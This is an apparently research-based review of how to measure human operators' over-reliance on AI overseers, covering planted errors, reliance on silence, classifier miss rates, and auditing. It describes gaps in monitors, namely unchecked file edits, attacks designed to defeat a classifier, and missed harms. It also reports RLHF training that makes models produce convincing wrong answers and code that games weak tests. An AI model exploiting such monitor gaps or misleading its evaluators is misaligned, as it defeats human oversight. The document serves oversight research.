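If an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and investigators plant one error in every 50, the operator meets about 21 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of one. This probably makes the operator more alert than usual, so if the planting lasts only a month, the measured catch rate will overstate the share of errors the operator catches during the rest of the year.

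For this reason, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planting as a remedy in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had students search for a letter T that was present in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, each with a T and feedback, into 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. A team that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore make its operators better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords, and their catch rate in drills would be higher than their catch rate for dangerous commands in general.

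Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with simulated tumours. They compared double reading, in which two people view each image, with single reading with enough targets planted to raise the overall frequency of targets from 4% to 44%. Planting increased both hits and false alarms, so people were more willing to report a tumour but apparently no better at recognising one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

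Keeping planted errors as rare as real ones avoids this distortion, but measuring one operator then takes too long. At one planted error per 1,000 emails, a doctor who handles 50 AI drafts a day would see one every 20 working days and need more than eight years to see 100. An organisation that wants a realistic rate can usually measure only how many errors groups of operators catch.

### Objections to planting errors

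Some staff will object to being deceived. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic, and airport screeners also know that they are monitored with planted images. An employer can do the same by announcing the programme and keeping only the timing secret. Operators who know about it may check more carefully, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

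Staff may also become anxious if any output could be a trick. Hunter and colleagues accept this and recommend monitoring morale. They point out that many companies already send employees fake scam emails for similar reasons. This shows that such exercises are workable, though they may still do harm. Individual scores are imprecise, so employers have good reason not to discipline anyone over a few missed errors.

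Drills also take time. If 2% of items are planted and each takes a minute to review, operators spend 20 minutes on them per 1,000 items. Writing the errors and holding debriefings add to that. But the usual alternative, searching outputs for real errors, takes time too. If 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to check about 2,000 to find 100 errors.

A harder problem is that operators may learn to recognise planted errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether rising scores at the airport they studied came from greater skill or from familiarity with the images. That airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when average scores approach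 90%. A software team could also mix planted errors with real past ones and ask operators to guess which are planted. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate is probably inflated.

Planted errors can also distort the trust they are meant to measure. An operator who meets 20 planted errors for every real one, and can't tell them apart, will reasonably conclude that the AI is much less dependable than it is. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may push people into under-reliance, or towards AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Investigators can reduce the risk of under-reliance by revealing each planted error soon after the decision and telling operators the AI's real error rate. However, prompt disclosure may lead airport screeners to assume wrongly that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat.

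## Measuring reliance on AI that checks other AI

Researchers who study alarms measure how people respond to a warning separately from how they respond when there is none. An airport screener who assumes a bag is safe because the system has reported no planted threat is responding to the absence of a warning. Operators of AI overseers do this all the time, since most of an overseer's verdicts are passes that require no action from them.

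### Alarms and silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while the alarm is silent. An operator complies with an AI overseer by upholding its blocks, and relies on it in Meyer's sense by not checking its passes. Because "reliance" usually has a broader meaning, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this second behaviour. Overrides of blocks measure compliance but not reliance on silence.

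Ideally, an operator's compliance with alarms depends on how many of them are correct, and reliance on silence depends on how often silence means safety. If an overseer raises many false alarms but never misses a problem, the operator should show little compliance but rely completely on its silence.

False alarms can reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some students had an alarm for the gauge. One version gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures, while another missed 32 of 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers measured compliance by how quickly students responded to true alarms, and reliance by how well they tracked the target before any alarm sounded, since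 looking at the gauge would worsen their tracking.

Students whose alarm missed failures tracked the target less well than those with a perfect alarm, but they responded to true alarms just as fast, in about 0.4 seconds. Those with many false alarms took about 1.7 seconds to respond and also tracked the target less well while the alarm was silent. If the same is true of AI overseers, an operator who starts opening actions the overseer has passed may have learned that it misses things, or may be fed up with its wrong blocks. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues more generally that compliance and reliance are observable behaviours, and that neither corresponds to a single state of trust.

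Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, turned the two responses into scores. They used the criterion *c*, which measures how suspicious something must look before a person reports a threat, and compared it with the same person's criterion when working without the warning system:

compliance = *c* without the system − *c* after an alarm

reliance on silence = *c* after an all-clear − *c* without the system

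Suppose an operator working without an overseer rejects 60% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a criterion of 0.51. Among the commands the overseer blocks, the operator rejects 90% of the harmful ones and 40% of the harmless ones, so the criterion falls to −0.51. Among the commands it passes, the operator rejects 40% of the harmful ones and 4% of the harmless ones, so the criterion rises to 1.00. Compliance is the size of the drop, about 1.0, and reliance on silence is the size of the rise, about 0.5.

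Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how good the overseer is. The formula for the best criterion implies an ideal value for each score:

ideal compliance = (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate]

ideal reliance on silence = (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ miss rate]

The harm from mistakes and the frequency of harmful commands cancel out if they are the same with and without the overseer. This operator's sensitivity, *d′*, is about 1.5. For an overseer with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the ideal values are about 3.5 for compliance and 1.2 for reliance on silence, so the operator trusts both blocks and passes too little. The calculation assumes that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to what the operator finds suspicious. This is only roughly true, since the planted commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

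Wiczorek and colleagues tested the scores on 60 students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids after seeing a red or green cue. Making green cues less accurate did not affect compliance with red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students showed no reliance on green cues, although 90% of those were right. In every condition, students would have told threats from non-threats better by always following the cues.

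### Silent misses in 10,000 actions

The error rates Anthropic published in 2026 for its action classifier show how much an override record leaves out. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the overseer misses 17% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest.

| | Overseer blocks | Overseer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
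| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

An operator who reviews all 123 blocks, upholds the 83 correct ones and overrides the other 40 has a perfect record, but the 17 silent misses still go ahead. The record would be the same with no silent misses or with 50. Timing data cannot reveal them either, because the operator never opened those actions.

An investigator needs two kinds of evidence to judge whether an operator trusts the overseer too much. The first is a random audit, in which someone checks a sample of passed actions to estimate how many are harmful. This shows how much the operator should rely on the overseer's silence. The second is the operator's own spot checks, in which they open passed actions without a prompt. These show how much the operator actually relies on that silence.

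An audit has to be large to find rare mistakes. A random sample of 500 passes has about a 41% chance of including none of the 17 silent misses. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would have to check about 1,600 passes, or a sixth of the total. An audit of 300 passes that finds nothing wrong is still compatible with nearly 100 silent misses.

Auditors can find more misses by checking the actions where misses are most likely. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, then a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flagged and clears most of it. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. In the 10,000-action example, the slower check would therefore clear about 812 flagged actions, including about 10 of the 17 silent misses. Auditing all 812 would take about half the work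 of auditing the 1,600-action sample and find about 10 misses instead of 3. Auditors would still need a random sample of the remaining passes to estimate the total number of misses.

The same reasoning helps judge an operator's spot checks. If a check costs $15 and always finds the problem, checking a random pass is worthwhile only if a silent miss costs more than about $8,700. For actions that the filter flagged and the slower check cleared, the threshold is about $1,200. An operator who opens a few dozen of these cleared actions may be watching the overseer more sensibly than one who opens hundreds of passes at random.

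Operators may also notice misses that an outside auditor would not. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not have authorised the agent to overwrite the shared history. An auditor reading the transcript could make the same mistake, but the user knows what they meant.

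Audit results averaged over a year can hide short periods of much greater danger. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models organisations whose people work alongside an automated checker. In its example, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8% of errors on average, but 78.5% when the checker first fails after working for a long time. These figures come from a mathematical model, not a real workplace, but they are a reason to audit outages separately.

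### How reliable the error rates are

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 harmful actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those at a higher or lower rate.

Other miss rates are lower, but they cover different kinds of harm. In the same set of tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. In a two-week test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half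 of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to defeat the classifier and were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. A secondary account of what appears to be the same test, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 20% of acceptable ones. Ambiguous tasks are probably much rarer in normal work, so these rates do not replace Anthropic's, but they suggest that relying on silence is riskier when instructions are vague.

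Part of the difference came from file edits that the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because developers can review and undo these edits later. A lack of warnings can therefore mean either that the classifier passed an action or that nothing checked it. A developer who doesn't know this may trust a check that never took place. Audit records should distinguish these cases and show whether anyone read the edits afterwards.

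Even when the classifier examines an action, only another check may reveal what it misses. Anthropic used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those run in auto mode, 2.4% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and the users who chose each mode may have been doing different work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often auto mode misses harm overall.

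### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how people rely on an AI overseer that gives them advice. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as the fact-checker's confidence.

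On 1,918 sentences with known answers, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individuals working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of people working alone was right 71.3% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts or arrangements of the fact-checker's output. The groups rated 611 sentences on which the fact-checker was fairly unsure, and the main results cover the 280 least certain. The researchers measured over-reliance as the drop in accuracy, compared with the group working alone, on sentences the fact-checker got wrong.

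| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. People who saw verdicts with reasoning were wrong on about 55% of the sentences that the AI had misjudged. But people working alone were wrong on 38.5% of the same sentences, so the AI's influence accounts for only about 16 percentage points of that error rate.

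Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people when the AI was right, but the harm when it was wrong almost cancelled out this benefit. Overall accuracy was 67.3% for people working alone and 69.8% for people who saw everything except the AI's confidence, but the difference was not significant. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence reached 73.3%, the only significant improvement. They did slightly better than people working alone even when the AI's verdict was wrong, although that difference could be due to chance.

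Showing a verdict with the AI's confidence, but without its reasoning, also led to over-reliance. Verdicts alone produced a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. Showing another group two opposing arguments about each sentence produced neither over-reliance nor any benefit, perhaps because people ignored the arguments. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance.

The study's measure of under-reliance is weaker. It counts every mistake people made when the AI was right, without subtracting the mistakes they would have made alone. People who saw only the evidence made such mistakes 20.7% of the time, even though they had no verdict to reject. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of over-reliance has a related problem, because the evidence may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong.

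In a later round with the same pool of participants, who by then had more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and its confidence, reduced it. People working alone were right 82.7% of the time on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some of that improvement may have come from weaker participants leaving the pool. An organisation that measures over-reliance against people working alone needs to repeat the comparison as its operators improve, because an old comparison group would make the AI look more helpful, and the operators less over-reliant, than they are.

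The most accurate arrangement left most decisions to the AI. It accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But by the study's figures, about 125 of its roughly 167 mistakes were confident AI verdicts that no person had reviewed, so records of how people handled the other sentences could not reveal them.

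### Code reviewers and AI critics

Research on AI code reviewers gives some evidence of how people treat material that an AI has not flagged. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers each review three small programs containing planted issues: one without help, one starting from a review written by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted issue. An AI did not write the code, so ChatGPT was not an AI overseer in the strict sense, but the developers' task was much like that of an operator working with one.

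Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. The final reviews that developers built on them contained a median of 50%, the same as the reviews developers wrote alone. If developers had found the remaining issues at the same rate as when working alone, the final reviews would have contained about 71%. They appear to have found only about 14% of the issues that ChatGPT missed. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median and because the issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find.

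The locations of developers' comments support the same conclusion. Developers commented on 484 different lines in total when working alone, but on 371 when they started from ChatGPT's reviews, and they mostly stayed near the places it had marked. The AI did not reduce the total number of planted issues found. But developers probably did worse on the code it had not flagged than they would have alone, so investigators should score flagged and unflagged material separately.

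The review that listed every planted issue was also presented as AI-generated. Developers who started from it usually kept every issue, but they saved no time because they still had to understand and check the comments. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI's review only after people have submitted their own. This would also give investigators the independent first judgement that the two-step protocol requires.

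*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a similar pattern with software that marks suspicious areas of a medical image. Participants missed far fewer tumours when the software had marked them, which the paper interprets as over-reliance on the markings.

More recent surveys of developers measure compliance better than reliance on silence. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on code they review are valid, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. These answers suggest healthy scepticism towards comments, but people can check every comment and still skip the code that has none. About a quarter of those who used AI for reviews used it to help decide which changes to focus on, which is where reliance on silence could do the most harm.

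Software can encourage this by design. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) tested a tool called Spotlight, which highlights the parts of a large code change that most need human attention. A top-five choice from Spotlight was 3.3 times as likely to fall on a real defect as one from an ordinary AI reviewer, but Spotlight's absolute precision and recall were modest. A reviewer who read only the highlighted parts would therefore miss many defects. To find out whether reviewers do this, a team could plant defects inside and outside the highlighted parts and compare the catch rates with those of reviewers who see no highlights.

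A human reviewer may still have comments on code when an AI reviewer has none. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 447 improvements that people had suggested in code reviews, and found that ChatGPT suggested only 10% of them. ChatGPT also raised many issues that people had not, about 40% of which were meaningful. People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things, so operators who stop checking the code themselves would miss many improvements.

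Sometimes an AI reviewer finds a defect but passes the code anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. An operator could catch such a mistake by reading the whole review rather than just the verdict, so logs should show whether the operator opened the explanation behind a pass. Rejections were easier to verify, since 216 of 232 included an input or a command with its result.

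Adding a person does not always improve on the AI alone. Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an early AI critic from OpenAI that found faults in other AI output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If the AI is more accurate than the operator, frequent agreement may be sensible, and an investigator has to look for the cases in which the operator could have added something.

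### Overseers that reject too much

Too many false alarms can make people ignore an overseer's correct warnings. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a developer said that automated reviews produce so many false positives that people start to ignore the feedback and miss real issues. A low compliance rate in such a team could mean that operators have learned how unreliable the warnings are, or that they have stopped reading them. Planting errors and measuring how often operators catch the ones the overseer correctly flags would help distinguish the two.

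In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, language models rejected more correct restaurant recommendations when the recommending AI described its own checks in detail. The average false-alarm rate across five models rose from 39% to 60%. Suppose an overseer with a 60% false-alarm rate reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and catches all 50. It also rejects 570 of the 950 correct ones, so 92% of its rejections are mistakes. An operator who overrides nine in ten rejections may seem to trust the overseer too little but could be handling them almost perfectly. All 380 recommendations the overseer passes are correct, so checking them would be wasted effort, although the findings of Dixon and colleagues suggest that so many false alarms would tempt operators to do it.

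The right override rate can also change without any change in the operator or the AI under review. In the experiment, about 60% of the reasons given for wrong rejections were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant's name, the worst model's false-alarm rate on detailed accounts fell from 96% to 65%. After a similar improvement, a team's operators should override fewer rejections. If their override rate stayed the same, they would be overriding more of the overseer's correct rejections or checking its rejections less carefully.

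The overseer's stated confidence may not help operators tell which rejections to question. The worst model's average stated confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Detailed accounts affected two Anthropic models much less, but these models still wrongly rejected 30% and 37% of correct recommendations when the accounts were most elaborate and the reviews had no labels. These rates come from 19 restaurant tasks, so a team needs to measure its own overseer's false-alarm rate before deciding that an operator overrides it too often.

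## Whether the measures hold across people, tasks and time

An operator's catch rate or override rate is worth acting on only if it reflects something lasting about how that operator works. Psychologists check this by testing whether the same person gets a similar score when tested again (repeatability), whether different measures of the same thing agree, and whether the score predicts later behaviour (predictive validity), which here means the errors an operator lets through in real work. Researchers have often compared measures with each other, but have seldom tested repeatability and have hardly tested predictive validity. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI advisers or older automation, not AI overseers.

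### Testing the same person twice

The usual statistic for repeatability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested 39 people twice, two weeks apart. Participants predicted the result of a lottery 153 times, using a chart of the true odds and video clips of a human adviser who was sometimes misleading. The intraclass correlation for how often people followed the adviser was below 0.5, both overall and in the part of the task where the adviser was consistently helpful. The researchers class values below 0.5 as poor. Accuracy was more repeatable, at 0.61.

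Suppose operators' over-reliance scores had a repeatability of 0.5, and a manager sent the worst-scoring tenth for retraining. Even without retraining, only about a third of them would be in the worst tenth again on a second test. The manager might therefore credit the course with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

People's scores can be much more consistent within one sitting. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) gave 780 employees in Türkiye 24 workplace decisions with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Those who did well on some decisions tended to do well on the others, with an internal consistency of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the score was the number of correct final decisions, which depends on reasoning ability as well as reliance, and nobody retook the test later. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (2025)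 found no trend over a session in how far people followed AI advice, but an average can stay steady while individuals change in opposite directions.

No published study appears to measure the same operators' reliance on an AI overseer on two occasions and report how well the scores match. The closest evidence comes from airport screeners, whose scores on planted images became reasonably repeatable after a hundred or more images.

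### Stated trust and behaviour

People who report more trust in automation tend to rely on it only slightly more, which suggests that stated trust and reliance do not measure the same thing. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people was "quite low". Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews the same question and reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust ratings and use of the automation, or agreement with it. Differences in stated trust therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour.

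Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but some of the samples were very small. The 0.71 came from six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Trust was more closely related to monitoring. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31.

Recent studies of AI advisers have found slightly stronger links. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' trust explained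 5.8% of the variation in their reliance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. The study also reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in following right advice and 21% in resisting wrong advice. Its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so the larger figures look like correlations misreported as percentages of variation.

When a trust questionnaire correlates weakly with behaviour, either measure may be at fault. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) compared several questionnaires with the same behaviour in 146 people who had initially disagreed with an AI's medical advice. The correlation with reliance was 0.35 for the new trust scale, 0.24 for an established survey of trust in automated systems and 0.07 for a measure of people's general propensity to trust. A researcher who had used only the propensity measure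 might have concluded that trust and reliance were unrelated.

The behavioural score may also be noisy. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who gave a first answer disagreed with the AI on roughly 6 of the 15 cases. With so few decisions per person, chance could account for about half of the variation in switch rates. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.35, even if the questionnaire had no measurement error.

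Or both measures may be sound, and trust may be only one of several influences on behaviour. Patton's own experiments support this explanation. People used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves, so trust alone did not fully predict how much they used it.

Correlations are much higher when researchers pool people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped interactions by the user's last reported level of trust, then compared the groups. Trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with switching to the AI's answer and at 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance. Pooling averages out the individual differences that weaken the other correlations. These results suggest that reliance rises with trust on average, but an investigator can't use them to infer one operator's trust from that operator's switches.

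More trust also doesn't mean better judgement about when to rely on an AI. The more trusting dermatologists followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. In the test by Mizrak and colleagues, where half the advice was wrong, trust in AI had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.007). One would expect this if trusting people accept more advice of both kinds, because the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancel out.

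Trust and behaviour can also change at different speeds. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If the same holds for AI overseers, operators may keep overriding an improved overseer for some time after their trust in it has risen.

### Agreement between behavioural measures

Behavioural measures don't always match one another either. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between agreement and switching, but part of this arises because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement.

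In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues found a clearer mismatch among professionals between how often they agreed with an AI and how much it influenced the quality of their decisions. They analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of AI-assisted diagnosis. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied widely between specialties. It was greatest for X-rays, while clinicians reading MRI scans tended to stay with their first answer. A hospital that compared only agreement rates would have missed this difference.

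Verification times and the share of readings opened also led to different conclusions in the life-support simulation. When two measures conflict, an investigator should first check whether they cover the same part of the operator's work.

### Whether care in one task carries over to another

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its permission requests without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues' (2026) *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the 97 less careful reviewers.

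The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey was too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. Its results are also compatible with careful reviewers having less than half the odds of approving actions this way. The specific habit of inspecting diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, did carry over. Developers who did this were less likely to wave through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

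Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% included noise and differences in which activities each developer was stricter about. On these figures, ratings for any two activities would have a correlation of only about 0.28 across developers, while an average over all 11 would have a reliability of about 0.8. A team that wants a general picture of an operator should therefore sample several kinds of work, even if that means fewer cases of each.

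These results are all self-reported. Developers decided for themselves what counted as "often" and "close review", and a conscientious person may admit to more lapses than a careless one. This could help explain the odd finding that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The sample was also not representative, and the questions concerned direct approval of an agent's actions. To find out whether developers who are careful at one task are also careful at another, researchers would need to plant errors in both the code and the permission requests that the same developers handle. No published study seems to have done this.

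### When measuring reliance changes it

The two-step protocol makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which may change how they respond to it. Spillner and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 146 people to the two-step protocol and 152 to a one-step version that showed the AI's prediction immediately. Everyone judged the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of them.

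People in the two-step group accepted wrong advice more often, with estimated odds about 1.6 times those of the one-step group (coefficient 0.46, *p* = 0.001). If people working in one step accepted half of the wrong advice, those working in two steps would accept about 61%. The two-step group also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

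The protocol had no overall effect on stated trust, but its effect depended on whether the AI explained its predictions. With explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 in the two-step group and 3.09 in the one-step group. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25, respectively. A team that used only the questionnaire would have missed the rise in over-reliance.

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on behaviour. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which the two-step protocol reduced over-reliance, and one by Fogliato and colleagues in which it made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with an AI. The new result rests on only four wrong predictions, a simulated AI and decisions with no real consequences. It is good evidence that the protocol can change behaviour, but it doesn't establish the direction of the change in other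 settings.

A two-step score describes how operators behave when they have to answer before seeing the overseer's verdict. Their usual over-reliance may be higher or lower if they normally see the verdict straight away. Comparisons between operators tested in the same way are safer, provided the protocol affects them all about equally. That may not be true of questionnaire answers, because Spillner and colleagues found that the protocol's effect on stated trust also depended on how well people thought they knew the subject.

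A team can measure the distortion by randomly assigning cases to a one-step or a two-step procedure and comparing how often operators accept wrong verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 50% to 61%, it would need about 300 wrong verdicts under each procedure. It can instead leave normal work undisturbed and use a control group that works without the AI, but this method scores operators only as a group, not individually.

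### From experiments to real work

Most of the experiments behind these measures were very different from an operator's job. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, 20 used a two-step protocol and 7 simulated the AI. They averaged about 309 participants, but nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Most were single sessions with yes-or-no decisions, so we can learn little from them about how reliance develops over months or how to score a long piece of generated text.

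Each of these features could affect the results. Novices may miss errors that professionals would catch, and people with nothing at stake may not bother to check. A simulated AI may lack the recurring weaknesses that would let an experienced operator learn when to doubt it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers still need to validate the measures across tasks and domains. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) also says it is an open question which measures of reliance generalise across domains.

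Predictive validity is the largest gap. In the study by Mizrak and colleagues, scores under AI advice correlated at 0.41 with scores on a separate six-question test of workplace decisions. Adding them to reasoning tests, experience and attitudes to AI raised the share of variation explained in the workplace test scores from about 9% to 20%. But employees took both tests in the same session, so tiredness or motivation on the day could have affected both, and the researchers do not claim to have predicted later performance. The airport study that compared planted images with covert tests came closer to real work, but it did not concern reliance on AI.

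No published study appears to have scored operators of an AI overseer and then checked whether the scores predicted which wrong verdicts the operators later accepted at work. Such a study would need about 85 operators for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 if the scores were perfectly repeatable, and about 170 if their repeatability were 0.5. Researchers would also have to audit enough of each operator's later decisions to count the errors accurately, including silent misses that the operator could have found with a spot check.

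## What happens to the measures when an AI is trained for approval

An operator's scores can change because the AI has changed, even if the operator works as before. This risk is greatest with an approval-trained AI, whose training rewards it when people accept, like or keep its output. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the AI to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. Some companies also train directly on what users accept and reject as they work.

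Training an AI for approval strengthens whatever wins approval, whether the output is better or only looks better. This can distort the measures even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The evidence comes from people who judged an AI's work directly or took its advice, but a company could train an AI overseer the same way, for example by rewarding it whenever developers uphold its blocks.

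### Wrong outputs become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the first controlled evidence that training for approval can make errors harder for people to catch. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

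One version of the question-answering model was trained on a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was trained on a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students tended to write only two or three simple tests.

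| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first of these settings, people's judgements after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

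The problem would not have shown up in timing data. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the wrong programs often passed all of them. These programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic. The trained question-answering model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

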